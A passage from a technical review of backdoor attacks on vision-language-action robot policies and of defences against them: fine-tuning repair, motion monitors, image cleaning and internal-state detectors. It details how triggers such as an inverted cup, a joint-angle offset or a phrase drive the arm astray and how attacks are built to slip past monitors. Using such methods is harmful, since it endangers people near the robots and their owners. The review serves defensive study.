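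Li and colleagues suspect that their clean data contained something like the trigger. Image training usually includes random shifts that leave black strips at the edges, and these strips may have looked enough like a black-and-white trigger for the network to unlearn its response to the trigger. In the two-weight model, t would then be slightly above zero on some clean examples, so v would receive a gradient.

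Their own method lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) to 7.2%. It fine-tunes one copy of the backdoored network to serve as a teacher. It then trains the backdoored network on clean images while making its attention maps, which show where in the image its layers respond, more like the teacher's. Nearly two years later, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) concluded that fine-tuning, or a variant called super-fine-tuning, easily defends against backdoor attacks.

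In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that clean fine-tuning worked well when the attacker had poisoned a large share of the training images, but mostly failed when the share was 1% or less. In the failed cases, the network's internal features for triggered images were mixed in with those for ordinary images of the attacker's chosen class. Clean training can alter features that the backdoor shares with the task, but it also preserves them if the task needs them, so sharing doesn't always help the defender.

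The table shows their average results for four attacks at the low poisoning rates.

| Treatment | Accuracy on clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Retrain the final layer only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Reset the final layer, then train everything | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Reset and freeze the final layer, then train the rest | 91.8% | 15.1% |

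Freezing a randomly reset final layer weakened the backdoor most, because it forced the earlier layers to build new features. Min and colleagues then developed feature-shift tuning, which resets the final layer and penalises any return towards its old weights. They reported a low attack success rate with less damage to accuracy.

But a low ASR didn't mean the backdoor was gone. The same two lead researchers retrained repaired networks for *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, using five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The backdoor came back quickly after every practical repair they tried. With feature-shift tuning, the ASR recovered to about 85% on average. Networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same retraining, so the repaired networks must have kept some of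 the old response. In 2026 Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in three repair methods, two of which the earlier study had also tested. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases.

One treatment that did hold up in the 2024 experiments was fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contained the real trigger. These images have t = 1, so training on them produces a gradient directly on v. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately create such images.

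None of the robot studies of clean fine-tuning included a retraining test, so it is unknown whether the backdoors that faded in OpenVLA would return as quickly as those in image classifiers. Researchers could also examine the policy's internal features. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) averages a network's features over triggered inputs, subtracts the average over clean inputs, and treats the result as the backdoor's direction. Anyone who has the trigger can recompute this direction after a defence. If an inverted cup still shifted a policy's features as far as it did before fine-tuning, but the arm completed its task, fine-tuning would have lowered the ASR without removing the backdoor.

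### Options for the owner of a policy

The simplest change for an owner is to train all the weights instead of using LoRA. A new LoRA adapter leaves the downloaded weights unchanged, so detaching it restores the original backdoor at full strength. An and colleagues tested only LoRA, so their results may understate what clean training can do. Full training can update every weight, but it won't have a gradient against the backdoor unless the clean data produce one. No published experiment compares full training with LoRA on the same backdoored robot policy.

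A higher learning rate has a similar limit. In the two-weight model, a tenfold increase still leaves 97.5% of v after 10,000 steps. A higher rate helps only where the trigger and the task share weights, because it moves those weights further. Min and colleagues tried higher rates on image classifiers and got slightly better results against one of four attacks, but with an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

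Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a defense should focus on the image and language parts, which ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. An owner could give them a higher learning rate than the action head, or replace them with trusted copies from the model's original developers. But replacement would discard whatever those parts had learned about robots, and resetting some modules hardly weakened INFUSE. The treatment that worked best for Min and colleagues has no obvious equivalent here, since a policy whose action head was randomly reset and then frozen might never learn to move well.

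All of these options could make the robot less skilled. In Huang and colleagues' test, the robot failed about twice as many ordinary tasks after 5,000 steps of clean training as it had before. That count includes only tasks in the test suite. A general-purpose policy trained heavily on ten tasks may lose more skill on the hundreds its owner left out, and none of these studies measured that loss.

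If a team suspects its training data rather than a downloaded model, adding trusted demonstrations before training to dilute the poisoned ones can help create a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small poisoned dataset that failed to produce a backdoor by itself could produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. When every example contains the trigger, a model can't tell whether the odd behaviour depends on the trigger or belongs to the task in general. Clean examples show it that the behaviour depends on the trigger. The experiments used language models and an image classifier, and the effect comes from training on the mixture, not from clean training afterwards.

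The content of the clean demonstrations may matter more than their number. Demonstrations recorded in cluttered, varied scenes could happen to include an everyday trigger, such as FlowHijack's inverted cup, together with the correct movement. Training on them would then directly counter the backdoor. Demonstrations from a tidy, unchanging workbench would be much less likely to include the trigger.

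## Checking speed, acceleration and smoothness

A motion check examines how the arm travels, not where it stops or what the policy's weights contain. It needs no retraining and, in its usual form, no trusted target for each task. Because policies such as π0 predict a whole action chunk before the arm moves, a monitor can test the planned movement and block it. An and colleagues write that FlowHijack gets past such checks, and Xu and colleagues write the same of SilentDrift, but neither group reports how often any detector raised an alarm.

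### What the check measures

Let p_t be the gripper's position at step t, and Δt the time between steps. The check computes the velocity, the acceleration and the jerk, which is the rate at which the acceleration changes:

v_t = (p_t − p_(t−1)) / Δt

a_t = (v_t − v_(t−1)) / Δt

j_t = (a_t − a_(t−1)) / Δt

An action is a change in position, so velocity is the action divided by Δt, and jerk comes from the second difference of three consecutive actions. For movements of 8, 8 and 12 mm, the second difference is 12 − 2·8 + 8, or 4 mm. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), a paper on making VLAs faster, measures the jerkiness of LIBERO runs as the average size of this difference.

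The monitor compares these values with fixed limits or with the values from normal runs. Many arms already enforce fixed limits. According to Franka Emika's *Robot and interface specifications*, the Panda arm aborts a motion if the commanded gripper speed exceeds 1.7 m/s, the acceleration 13 m/s² or the jerk 6,500 m/s³. These limits protect the machine and are very loose for catching a backdoor. If a policy issues 20 actions per second and the arm jumps from 8 mm per step to 40 mm, its speed rises fivefold, from 0.16 to 0.80 m/s, but the average acceleration over that step is 12.8 m/s², just under the limit.

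Comparing motion with normal runs is a stricter check and should catch a backdoor that makes the arm lurch or thrash. But a pose-locked arm that has frozen exceeds no upper limit, so the monitor also needs a rule against standing still for too long. A sudden gripper release, as in DropVLA, may leave the arm's path unchanged, so the monitor must also read the gripper command and check whether the arm is above the place where the object belongs.

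Xu and colleagues say that standard trajectory checks easily flag both sudden releases and redirection to a wrong object, but they cite a textbook on trajectory planning rather than testing the claim. The claim is probably wrong for redirection, because a GoBA policy has learned from demonstrations to pick up the attacker's box and can do it as smoothly as it picks up the soup.

The closest result to a measured alarm rate is for random network distillation, the detector in the *TMT* comparison that learns which robot states are familiar. On familiar tasks, it detected 60% of DropVLA runs and falsely rejected 4.4% of harmless ones. Its first alarm came on average about 26 predictions after the trigger appeared, so it was probably responding to the failed grasps that followed rather than the release itself. On unfamiliar tasks, it detected 16.8% and falsely rejected 30.4%. This detector uses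 states rather than speed or jerk, so a dedicated gripper check might do better.

### FlowHijack's speed profile

An and colleagues' evidence that a robot moves normally under FlowHijack is a plot of the gripper's speed during one task, putting a bowl on a plate. The plot compares a clean π0, the full attack with initial perturbation, and a version of the attack trained without the mimicry term. The mimicry term matches the size of the triggered velocities to that of the normal ones.

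The clean policy's speed follows a smooth bell curve that peaks at 6 to 7 m/s. The speed of the version without the mimicry term swings rapidly and exceeds 20 m/s. The full version's speed stays close to the clean policy's.

The violent swings are surprising because the target in initial perturbation is only the correct movement plus a small constant offset. They may occur because the backdoor term trains the network on triggered scenes only up to τ = 0.4. Without the mimicry term, the network gets no training on those scenes for the rest of the path, so its velocities there could be erratic.

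The units on the plot can't be right. The plotted speeds are about four times the Panda's limit during normal motion and twelve times during the attack. LIBERO simulates the same arm, and *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a benchmark built on LIBERO, states that a full-scale action moves the gripper by 5 cm along each axis. *Composite Controllers*, from the documentation for robosuite, the simulation software LIBERO uses, gives 20 or 30 actions per second as typical rates. Even at 30, a policy can command at most 1.5 m/s along one axis, or 2.6 m/s along all three at once.

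An and colleagues may have plotted raw action values, in which 1 stands for 5 cm, as if they were metres. At 20 actions per second, a full-scale movement along one axis would appear as 20 m/s, which fits the plot. The true speeds would be about 0.3 m/s for the normal run and a little over 1 m/s for the version without the mimicry term. If so, even that violent version stayed below the Panda's speed limit, and only a comparison with normal runs would have flagged its speed.

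Even if the units are wrong, the shapes of the curves show that the mimicry term can make the attack's speed look normal in one run, but not how often a monitor would catch the attack. An and colleagues define their stealth measure as the deviation from the normal speed profile, but give no value for it, and they plot neither acceleration nor jerk. Their conclusion that the attack bypasses "kinematic detectors" therefore goes further than their evidence. A speed check would probably still force an attacker to include something like the mimicry term, but the attack works about as well with that term as without it.

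### Drift within a chunk

SilentDrift produces a similar near miss by a simpler route. The trigger, a small red circle in the camera image, appears when the gripper is within 15 cm of the object. The policy then adds a small offset to each action. The offsets δ add up over a chunk of K actions:

total drift = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

A change of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over 50 steps before the policy takes in a new image. Xu and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 93.2% on VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with half a billion parameters, and 92.7% on π0. Both figures measure the drop in success relative to clean success.

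The drift needs some distance to build up. When the trigger appeared only 5 cm from the object, the attack success rate was low because, according to Xu and colleagues, too little of the movement was left. A monitor would therefore have to react during roughly the last 15 cm of the approach, which the arm covers in about a second at 0.16 m/s.

Xu and colleagues argue that a constant offset would give the attack away, because the arm's velocity would jump the moment the offset began. They scale the offset with a curve from computer graphics called Smootherstep, where s runs from 0 at the start of the attack window to 1 at its end:

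S(s) = 6s⁵ − 15s⁴ + 10s³

The curve rises from 0 to 1, and its slope and curvature are zero at both ends. Xu and colleagues conclude that the added velocity and acceleration are zero when the drift starts and stops.

That would be true if the curve described the gripper's position, but they add it to the actions, which behave like velocities. The added velocity starts at zero and reaches its maximum at the end of the window, where S is 1. Their algorithm then stops adding the offset, so the extra velocity drops to zero in one step, which is the kind of jump the curve was meant to avoid.

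The jump is even larger than the one from a constant offset. Smootherstep averages one half over the window, so its peak must be twice the constant offset to produce the same drift. For a drift of 5 cm over 50 steps, at 20 steps per second:

| Offset | At the start | At the end | Largest sudden change | Acceleration from that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 mm per step | 1 mm per step | 1 mm per step | 0.4 m/s² |
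| Smootherstep, added to the actions | 0 | 2 mm per step | 2 mm per step | 0.8 m/s² |

A defender probably can't make much use of this flaw. Both accelerations are a small fraction of the Panda's limit of 13 m/s², and the jerk, at most 16 m/s³, is even further below its limit. A policy that learns from such movements may also smooth out the final drop, and an attacker could fix the flaw. The small size of the offset seems to hide the drift more than its smoothness does, since at 1 mm per step even the crude version would stay within the arm's limits.

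The appendix describes a detection protocol that uses human replay, a kinematic sensor and an analysis of training loss. A table there has a tick for SilentDrift under "Kinematic Sensor" and crosses for BadVLA, GoBA and an earlier version of DropVLA. The paper does not specify the detector, threshold or alarm rate behind these marks. The claim that SilentDrift evades motion checks therefore rests on the mathematics of the curve, which fails at the end of the window, and on a comparison of paths and video frames.

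### Averaging chunks and looking more often

Some policies predict a new chunk before the old one runs out and average the overlapping predictions. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced action chunking for robot policies of this kind, used this averaging to make movements smoother and more accurate. In an example from *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), a policy predicts 16 steps at a time and makes a new prediction every two steps. It therefore predicts the movement at step 100 eight times, at steps 86, 88 and so on up to 100.

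Averaging works well against random errors, which partly cancel. If K predictions have independent errors of the same size, their average has a typical error smaller by a factor of √K. But a backdoor's errors aren't independent. If the trigger was in view for all eight predictions and each is 2 mm too far to the right, so is their average. Averaging also makes any sudden start to the attack more gradual, because the corrupted predictions replace the clean ones over several steps. Xu and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a shield for the attack.

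*Median Temporal Ensembling* takes the median instead, which ignores outliers as long as they are a minority. This would briefly delay the trigger's effect. With eight predictions for each step and a new one every two steps, corrupted predictions become the majority when the fifth arrives, eight steps after the trigger appears, or 0.4 seconds at 20 steps per second. After that, the median follows the drift.

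Xu and colleagues reduced the chunk to a single action, so the policy took in a new image at every step, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 56.1%. They write that the policy can then correct any disturbance at once, but the attack still removed more than half of the policy's clean success, which contradicts this. The lack of new images within a chunk is therefore only part of the problem.

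A likely reason is that every new image also contains the trigger, so the policy keeps adding the malicious offset while it steers back. The error then settles where the offset and the correction balance, as it can when drift builds up over successive action chunks. Using new images more often limits how far the arm drifts but doesn't remove the cause.

Training a policy on shorter chunks can also make it succeed less often. In the 2023 study of bimanual manipulation, policies trained to predict one action at a time succeeded in 1% of runs, compared with 44% for policies trained on chunks of 100 actions. The drop may be smaller for a modern VLA, since those were small policies trained for delicate two-handed tasks. An owner could also keep a policy trained on long chunks and execute only the first few actions of each, which avoids retraining but requires many more predictions per second.

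### Slow deviations and false alarms

The best measurements of how much harder slow deviations are to detect than sudden ones come from a surgical robot. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) added artificial deviations to recordings of normal operation and looked for the smallest that a monitor could detect. Its learned detector, which examines 227 milliseconds at a time, could detect a sudden step of 0.019 degrees in one joint, but a deviation that built up evenly over the window had to reach 0.174 degrees. Any drift slower than about 0.77 degrees per second (0.174 degrees / 0.227 seconds) therefore went undetected, however far the joint eventually moved.

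A lower threshold doesn't help much, because normal movement varies too. This monitor makes about 15,850 decisions per hour, so a false alarm on one decision in a thousand would mean about 16 interruptions an hour. Zhang and colleagues needed a separate test to detect the slow stretching of the robot's cables. That test compared readings over hours with an external sensor.

For SilentDrift, the equivalent would be to examine the arm's whole approach rather than a quarter of a second of it, but the monitor would need something to compare the approach with. Zhang and colleagues study attackers who tamper with commands or sensor readings inside the control system, so a monitor can look for signals that disagree, such as a motor torque that doesn't fit the reported motion. A backdoored policy issues the wrong command itself and the arm carries it out exactly, so these signals agree.

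The remaining option is to compare a run with earlier harmless runs, but those can vary widely in speed. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan et al., 2026) changed the speed of trained policies while they were running. On four real-robot tasks, the arm ran at between 0.38 and 1.97 times its usual speed and succeeded in 94.0% of runs, about the same as at normal speed. A monitor trained on the usual speed profile would probably reject many of these runs. If the owner widened the monitor's limits to accept them, the monitor would also accept a fivefold range of speeds from a backdoored policy.

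Checking for sharp changes of direction has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues measure the turn between two consecutive movements as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. In human demonstrations of five LIBERO tasks, this value peaked during grasping and placing, partly because people slow down and hesitate then. The check would therefore have to allow the sharpest turns near the object, where SilentDrift acts.

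Such a check would miss a steady drift anyway. If the arm moves forward 8 mm per step and starts to drift sideways by 1 mm per step, its direction of movement changes once, by about 7 degrees, which gives a value of only 0.008. After that, the direction stays constant and the value returns to zero.

### Direction relative to the goal

Those 7 degrees are enough to ruin the task. Suppose the gripper has to travel 40 cm in a straight line, and a backdoor turns the whole path by 7 degrees without changing its speed. The gripper misses by

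2 · 40 cm · sin(3.5°) ≈ 4.9 cm

At every moment, the speed and the magnitudes of the acceleration and jerk are the same as in the correct movement, so no threshold on them can separate the two movements.

A check on direction could, if it knew where the object was. It would measure the angle between the gripper's motion and the straight line from the gripper to the object. In a perfect straight reach this angle is zero throughout. In the turned one it grows as the gripper approaches:

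| Distance travelled | Angle between the motion and the line to the object |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 7° |
| 20 cm | 14° |
| 30 cm | 27° |
| 35 cm | 46° |

The angle is easiest to detect late, when little time is left. At 0.16 m/s, the gripper covers the last 10 cm in about 0.6 seconds. A monitor could gain time by computing the angles for the whole planned chunk before the arm moves.

This version of the motion check loses its main convenience because it again needs a trusted target, and that target must be more precise than the one the end-point filter needs. When the gripper is 11 cm away, a 2 cm error in the object's estimated position can change the angle by about 10 degrees. If the monitor uses the centre of a bowl as the target but the robot correctly reaches for the rim, 6 cm from the centre, the angle at that distance is about 30 degrees, which would make the harmless reach look more suspicious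 than the attack.

Real arms also rarely move in straight lines. They lift over obstacles and come down on an object from above, so the monitor would have to learn how the angle normally changes during each kind of grasp. Neither An and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested such a check, although both attacks constrain the direction of movement much less than its speed.

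## Cleaning the camera image

Cleaning the camera image is meant to keep the trigger from reaching the policy, whereas a motion check can react only after the policy has produced a movement. Cleaning leaves the backdoor in the weights, but when it works, the robot goes on to finish its task, which it can't do if a filter rejects the run.

Some methods degrade the whole image with compression, noise or blur, which is meant to disrupt the trigger while keeping the bowl and the plate recognizable to the robot. Others look for a suspicious region and mask or redraw only that region.

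### Compression, noise and blur

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones. At quality 20, the standard brightness table has a step of about 248 for the finest pattern and 40 for the block's average brightness, which JPEG stores multiplied by eight.

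Suppose a trigger is a faint checkerboard that makes alternate pixels four levels brighter or darker, on a scale from 0 to 255. On a plain background, its strongest component is 26, which rounds to zero, so the trigger disappears. A mug that is 60 levels darker than the table changes the average-brightness value by 8 × 60 = 480, which is exactly 12 rounding steps, so the mug stays in the image.

Blur is just as selective. A Gaussian blur with a width of 0.8 pixels leaves less than a tenth of the contrast in stripes one pixel wide, but barely changes a mug 30 pixels across. A treatment strong enough to hide a trigger mug would probably also hide the mugs and bowls that the policy has to recognise to do its job.

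Three groups tested these treatments on their own attacks. The table shows the results, in percent, for the strongest setting each group used. The INFUSE and BadVLA figures are averages over four LIBERO suites, and the redirection figures are for LIBERO-Spatial.

| Attack and policy | Treatment | Clean success | Attack measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE, OpenVLA | None | 95.0 | Normalised ASR | 95.3 |
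| | JPEG, quality 20 | 90.8 | | 87.5 |
| | Noise, 0.08 | 91.5 | | 91.5 |
| BadVLA, OpenVLA | None | 95.8 | Normalised ASR | 98.8 |
| | JPEG, quality 20 | 95.2 | | 97.7 |
| | Noise, 0.08 | 91.3 | | 94.1 |
| Redirection to a cup, OpenVLA-OFT | None | 95.2 | Target success | 86.4 |
| | JPEG, quality 75 | 92.4 | | 75.2 |
| | Blur, 0.8 pixels | 91.0 | | 72.6 |

The drops for INFUSE and BadVLA are even smaller than they look, because the normalised formula also falls with clean success. Solving it for T, the success rate with the trigger, gives

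T = T₀ · (1 − ASR · C₀/C)

For INFUSE, Zhou and colleagues report averages of C₀ = 96.4% and T₀ = 95.4% for the unpoisoned model. These give a T of about 3.1% with no treatment, 6.8% at JPEG quality 20 (the heaviest compression) and 3.4% with the strongest noise. The heaviest compression made fewer than four more triggered runs in a hundred succeed, and it made about four more clean runs in a hundred fail.

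The treatments do not seem to have helped at all against BadVLA. As in its retraining test, the published ASRs imply that T was zero, except on LIBERO-Spatial, where the formula's cap could hide an occasional success. The strongest noise lowered clean success on LIBERO-Object by ten points.

*TrustVLA* repeated the heaviest compression and noise on both attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE. The robot failed every triggered run in every suite. On the long tasks, the noise lowered the success rate on runs without the trigger from 94.0% to 85.0% for BadVLA and from 92.6% to 85.0% for INFUSE.

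The redirection attack by Huang and colleagues lost more, even though they used milder treatments. Some of that loss occurred because the policy performed worse in general. But target success divided by clean success also fell, from 90.8% to 81.4% with compression and 79.8% with blur, so the general decline leaves about ten points unexplained. Damage to the trigger may explain some of them. Huang and colleagues had optimised the cup's surface texture, position and size, and an unoptimised cup gave a target success rate of only 20.4%. Blur could remove part of the texture without changing the cup's size or position. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the instructed task still failed after either treatment.

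Zhou and colleagues say INFUSE is resistant because an object trigger relies on robust features of the object, not on fragile image detail, which fits the JPEG example. They also suggest that having the backdoor in stable weights helps, but that can hardly be the reason, since compression changes the image before any weight acts on it.

### Redrawing suspicious regions

A more selective defence must first find the trigger. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, looked for it in the policy's vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each into a visual token, a list of numbers. Attention was similar for clean and triggered images in the early layers, but in the deeper layers it moved from the task's objects to the trigger.

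Their defence, called Bera, uses this shift. It needs access to the tokens and attention maps, but no triggered examples and no retraining of the policy. It works as follows:

1. Take about a fifth of the successful clean runs and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of their final-layer tokens.
2. For each token b in a new image, compute its distance from normal, s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ), and flag the token if s is above a threshold. With only one feature, s would be the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.
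3. In each layer from the middle of the network to the end, average the attention that each image token receives. Sort the tokens into six groups by this average and flag the group with the highest attention. Pool the flagged tokens from all these layers.
4. Keep only the tokens that both tests flagged, and mask the corresponding patches of the image.
5. Redraw the masked patches from their surroundings with a separate decoder, then give the new image to the unchanged policy.

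Neither test would be safe to use alone. If clean tokens exceeded the distance threshold 1% of the time, the distance test would wrongly flag about two tokens in an ordinary 196-token image. The attention test flags something in every image, because some group of tokens always has the highest attention. In a clean image, that group may well contain the object the robot should pick up.

Li and colleagues chose six groups to match the six joints of the arm, although joints have no obvious link to patterns of attention. The number may not matter much. *PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, describes a closely related defence for models that answer questions about images. That defence worked about equally well with three different grouping methods.

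The decoder is a more serious weak point. Li and colleagues trained it to fill in randomly hidden patches, but it also receives a summary of the complete original image, including the trigger. The decoder could therefore learn to redraw the trigger that the mask was supposed to remove.

The main experiment suggests that this rarely happened. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view, and it made the robot do something dangerous, such as hit a teddy bear or the table. Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a policy for robot hands, with 30 trials per condition. The table shows their percentages as numbers of trials. An attack counts as successful only if the robot performs the attacker's action.

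| Policy and task | Clean successes, before → after | Successful attacks, before → after | Triggered runs completed with Bera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, grasp a can | 28 → 27 | 29 → 2 | – |
| OpenVLA, lift a cube | 23 → 22 | 28 → 1 | – |
| OpenVLA, pull out a tissue | 22 → 21 | 28 → 1 | – |
| OpenVLA, shake hands | 26 → 26 | 27 → 2 | – |
| DexGraspVLA, grasp a can | 28 → 27 | 29 → 1 | 25 |
| DexGraspVLA, lift a cube | 26 → 26 | 27 → 3 | 21 |
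| DexGraspVLA, pull out a tissue | 23 → 23 | 28 → 4 | 20 |
| DexGraspVLA, shake hands | 28 → 27 | 28 → 2 | 23 |

Successful attacks fell from 224 of 240 trials to 16. With DexGraspVLA, the robot also completed 89 of 120 triggered trials, not far below the 103 it completed without a trigger. This is much stronger evidence that the defence works than a low attack success rate alone, because a robot that freezes would also have a low rate.

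The other defences in the comparison did far worse. The best of them, DeDe, masks random parts of the image before reconstructing it. The robot completed 34% of triggered trials with DeDe and 16% with ZIP, which blurs the whole image and regenerates it with a diffusion model. ZIP also cut DexGraspVLA's successful clean trials on the tissue task from 23 to 11. When Li and colleagues blanked the suspicious tokens without redrawing the patches, the average of clean success and attack prevention fell from 87.5% to 68.3%.

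Bera reduced the number of clean successes by five in 240 trials, or about two percentage points. With so few trials, the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about nine points. A loss toward the higher end is plausible, because a similar method in *PurMM* lowered one model's accuracy on clean science questions from 97.9% to 90.3%.

Li and colleagues report no timings. Each of their demonstrations pairs one image, taken before the arm moves, with the whole path to the grasp, so Bera may have had to clean only one image per trial. A policy like π0 takes in two or three new images at every prediction, and each would need its own search and reconstruction.

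Bera also worked well on two humanoid robots and a UR5 industrial arm, without tuning for each robot. It worked less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fits the scene better than a checkerboard. Li and colleagues show this only in a chart, but Jiang and colleagues report attack success rates for their own method of 0.8% with a plain patch and 5.8% with a logo that blended into the picture.

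### Sanitising the area around the task

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* uses a simpler rule to protect the objects that the robot needs. The defence first segments images from clean demonstrations into task objects and surroundings. While the robot is working, the defence searches only the surroundings, using the policy's attention to find suspicious regions. It alters the pixels in any such region before the image reaches the policy. The paper does not specify the threshold for suspicion or what replaces the pixels.

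The tests ran a small policy that takes no language instructions on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In one task, the arm sorts grey and black screws into two containers. In the other, it collects workshop items and sorts them by colour. The triggers were ordinary workshop objects near the edge of the camera's view, and they made the arm drop what it was lifting. Without a defence, the attack worked in 8 to 10 of 10 triggered runs, depending on the arm and task.

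The defence was tested only on screw sorting, in five triggered runs. The robot completed all five, but the paper also counts one successful attack. Both can be true only if the arm dropped a screw and then recovered, or if the counts come from different runs. Clean fine-tuning did much worse in the same comparison, with three or four successful attacks and no completed runs. Even so, five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%.

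The study does not report how often the filter spoils a harmless run, but it measures speed by counting the task cycles completed in ten minutes. On a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 31 cycles without the filter and 32 with it, so any delay was too small to detect. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that can be mounted on a robot, the count fell from 32 to 29, which adds about two seconds to a 19-second cycle. These counts suggest that the filter seldom stopped the robot from working, although the paper doesn't state whether a cycle had to succeed to count.

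### Triggers that are hard to mask

Both defences assume that the trigger occupies a separate region of the image that the task does not need. A checkerboard or a stray tool at the edge of the table meets both conditions. Many other triggers do not, and researchers have measured very few of them.

| Trigger | Can a mask isolate it? | Tests of image cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard or block | Yes | Bera |
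| Bottle cap or workshop object | Yes, but it is harder to notice | Bera; industrial arms |
| Inverted cup | Only if the task does not use the cup | None |
| Open drawer | Only if the task does not use the drawer | None |
| The arm's starting pose | No, because it also arrives as joint readings | Compression and an attention-based defence |
| A phrase in the instruction | No, because it is not in the image | None |

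When the task is to put a bowl on a plate, FlowHijack's inverted-cup trigger looks harder to find than to remove. Redrawing the cup upright or painting it out would break the trigger. But Bera flags a token only if it is far from normal, and An and colleagues chose triggers like this one to blend into an ordinary scene. If the cup's tokens resemble those of ordinary objects in the clean reference runs, the cup could pass the distance test even if it receives a lot of attention.

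The erased cup is also still on the table, and the arm may knock it over because the policy's input no longer shows it. The risk is worse with another of FlowHijack's triggers, a person wearing a watch. Painting over only the watch would do little harm, but painting over the person would hide someone standing within reach of the arm. Neither Li and colleagues nor the industrial-arm study measured collisions with erased objects.

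An open drawer is even harder to remove as a trigger if the instruction is to put a bowl inside it. The industrial filter would treat the drawer as a task object and leave it in the image. Bera could mask it, but the decoder would then have to draw something in its place, and no drawing can both remove the trigger and show the policy the true scene. Drawing an open drawer restores the trigger, while drawing a closed one may lead the policy to try to pull open a drawer that is already open.

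The same problem can arise without an attack. If the robot is supposed to pick up an unfamiliar can, the can's tokens may be far from the reference tokens and also draw the most attention, and Bera uses those two signs to choose what to erase. The published trials used the same tasks as the reference runs, so they do not show how often Bera would erase a new but legitimate target.

An attacker could also put a trigger on a task object on purpose. The industrial-arm paper acknowledges that this would bypass its filter, but notes that the arm would often block the camera's view of the trigger. *TrustVLA* says that when a trigger cannot be separated from a task object, a defence should stop the robot rather than promise to restore the task.

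State Backdoor, an attack by Guo and colleagues, is triggered by a small change in the arm's joint angles at the start of a run. A maintenance technician could make this change while calibrating the robot. The policy receives the angles as numbers, separately from the camera image, so the attack does not need the camera. On a low-cost six-joint arm, the attack made the robot fail in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered runs across five tasks and five policies, including π0 and OpenVLA.

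Guo and colleagues tested image defences against this attack. When they reduced JPEG quality to 50, the robot still failed 86% of triggered runs, and its success rate on clean runs dropped considerably. Semantic Shield, a training method that steers a model's attention towards meaningful parts of the image, lowered the average failure rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%. These results are unsurprising, because neither defence changes the joint readings. Bera would not change them either, even if it painted the whole arm out of the image. A more promising defence would be to have a trusted controller move the arm to a standard starting pose before every run, but Guo and colleagues did not try this.

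Cleaning the image, however thoroughly, also leaves a trigger phrase in the instruction unchanged. The industrial-arm paper says that its filter does not cover phrases and proposes cleaning the instruction as well, but it reports no experiment on this. Triggers that pair a phrase with a visible object, like the one in an attack that Huang and colleagues compare with their own, could be easier to stop. If that backdoor needs both, erasing the object might be enough.

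## Monitoring the policy's internal computation

Image cleaning works only if a defence can find the trigger in the picture. A monitor of the policy's internal computation looks for the trigger's effects inside the network, so it could in principle detect a trigger whether it is an inverted cup, a phrase or a joint angle. An and colleagues end FlowHijack by calling for defences that inspect a policy's "internal generative dynamics", but they did not build or test one. The two detectors that other groups have built for VLA backdoors inspect something else.

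### Three meanings of "dynamics"

Researchers use "dynamics" for at least three things, and a check on one may reveal nothing about the others.

- **Robot motion** is the arm's movement through space, including its speed, acceleration and jerk. A check on it needs only the planned or executed movement.
- **The vector field** is the set of velocities that turn random noise into an action chunk. This is what An and colleagues mean. Only flow-matching policies such as π0 and π0.5 have one, so there is nothing of the kind to inspect in OpenVLA or OpenVLA-OFT.
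- **Layer-to-layer change** is the way the network's internal representation of a scene develops from one layer to the next. Every VLA has layers, so this kind of check works on any of them if the owner can read the model's internal values.

For each new observation, π0 runs its image-and-language part once, then runs a separate action expert ten times to turn noise into an action. TrustVLA and TMT, the two detectors built for VLA backdoors, examine the large pretrained part that processes images and language, but not the vector field that the action expert computes.

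### TrustVLA: how certain the network is across the image

*TrustVLA*, from July 2026, measures how much evidence the network has accumulated at each point in the image. At every layer, it takes the internal values for each token and passes them through the language model's output layer, as if the model had to name the next word there. This gives a score for each of the V entries in the vocabulary. The sum of the exponentials of these scores is the token's evidence, E, and its uncertainty is

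EU = V / (E + 2V)

Uncertainty varies across an ordinary scene, but it became nearly uniform in the later layers when the BadVLA or INFUSE trigger was in view. The paper attributes this to the trigger adding the same component to every token, which swamps the differences between them. For example, if V is 100 and two tokens have evidence of 100 and 300, their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20, a difference of 0.13. If the trigger multiplies both amounts of evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, a difference of only 0.05.

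The detector's score is the sum of five statistics, each measured relative to harmless runs. Two are the mean and minimum uncertainty, two describe how much evidence accumulates, and one is the spread of uncertainty across the image at the first layer. None of them directly measures uniformity in the later layers, so the detector probably responds more to the rise in evidence than to the uniformity that the paper emphasises. The detector flags an image as suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold set near the top of the range for harmless runs.

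TrustVLA then tries to repair the image:

1. Find the image tokens that receive much more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole.
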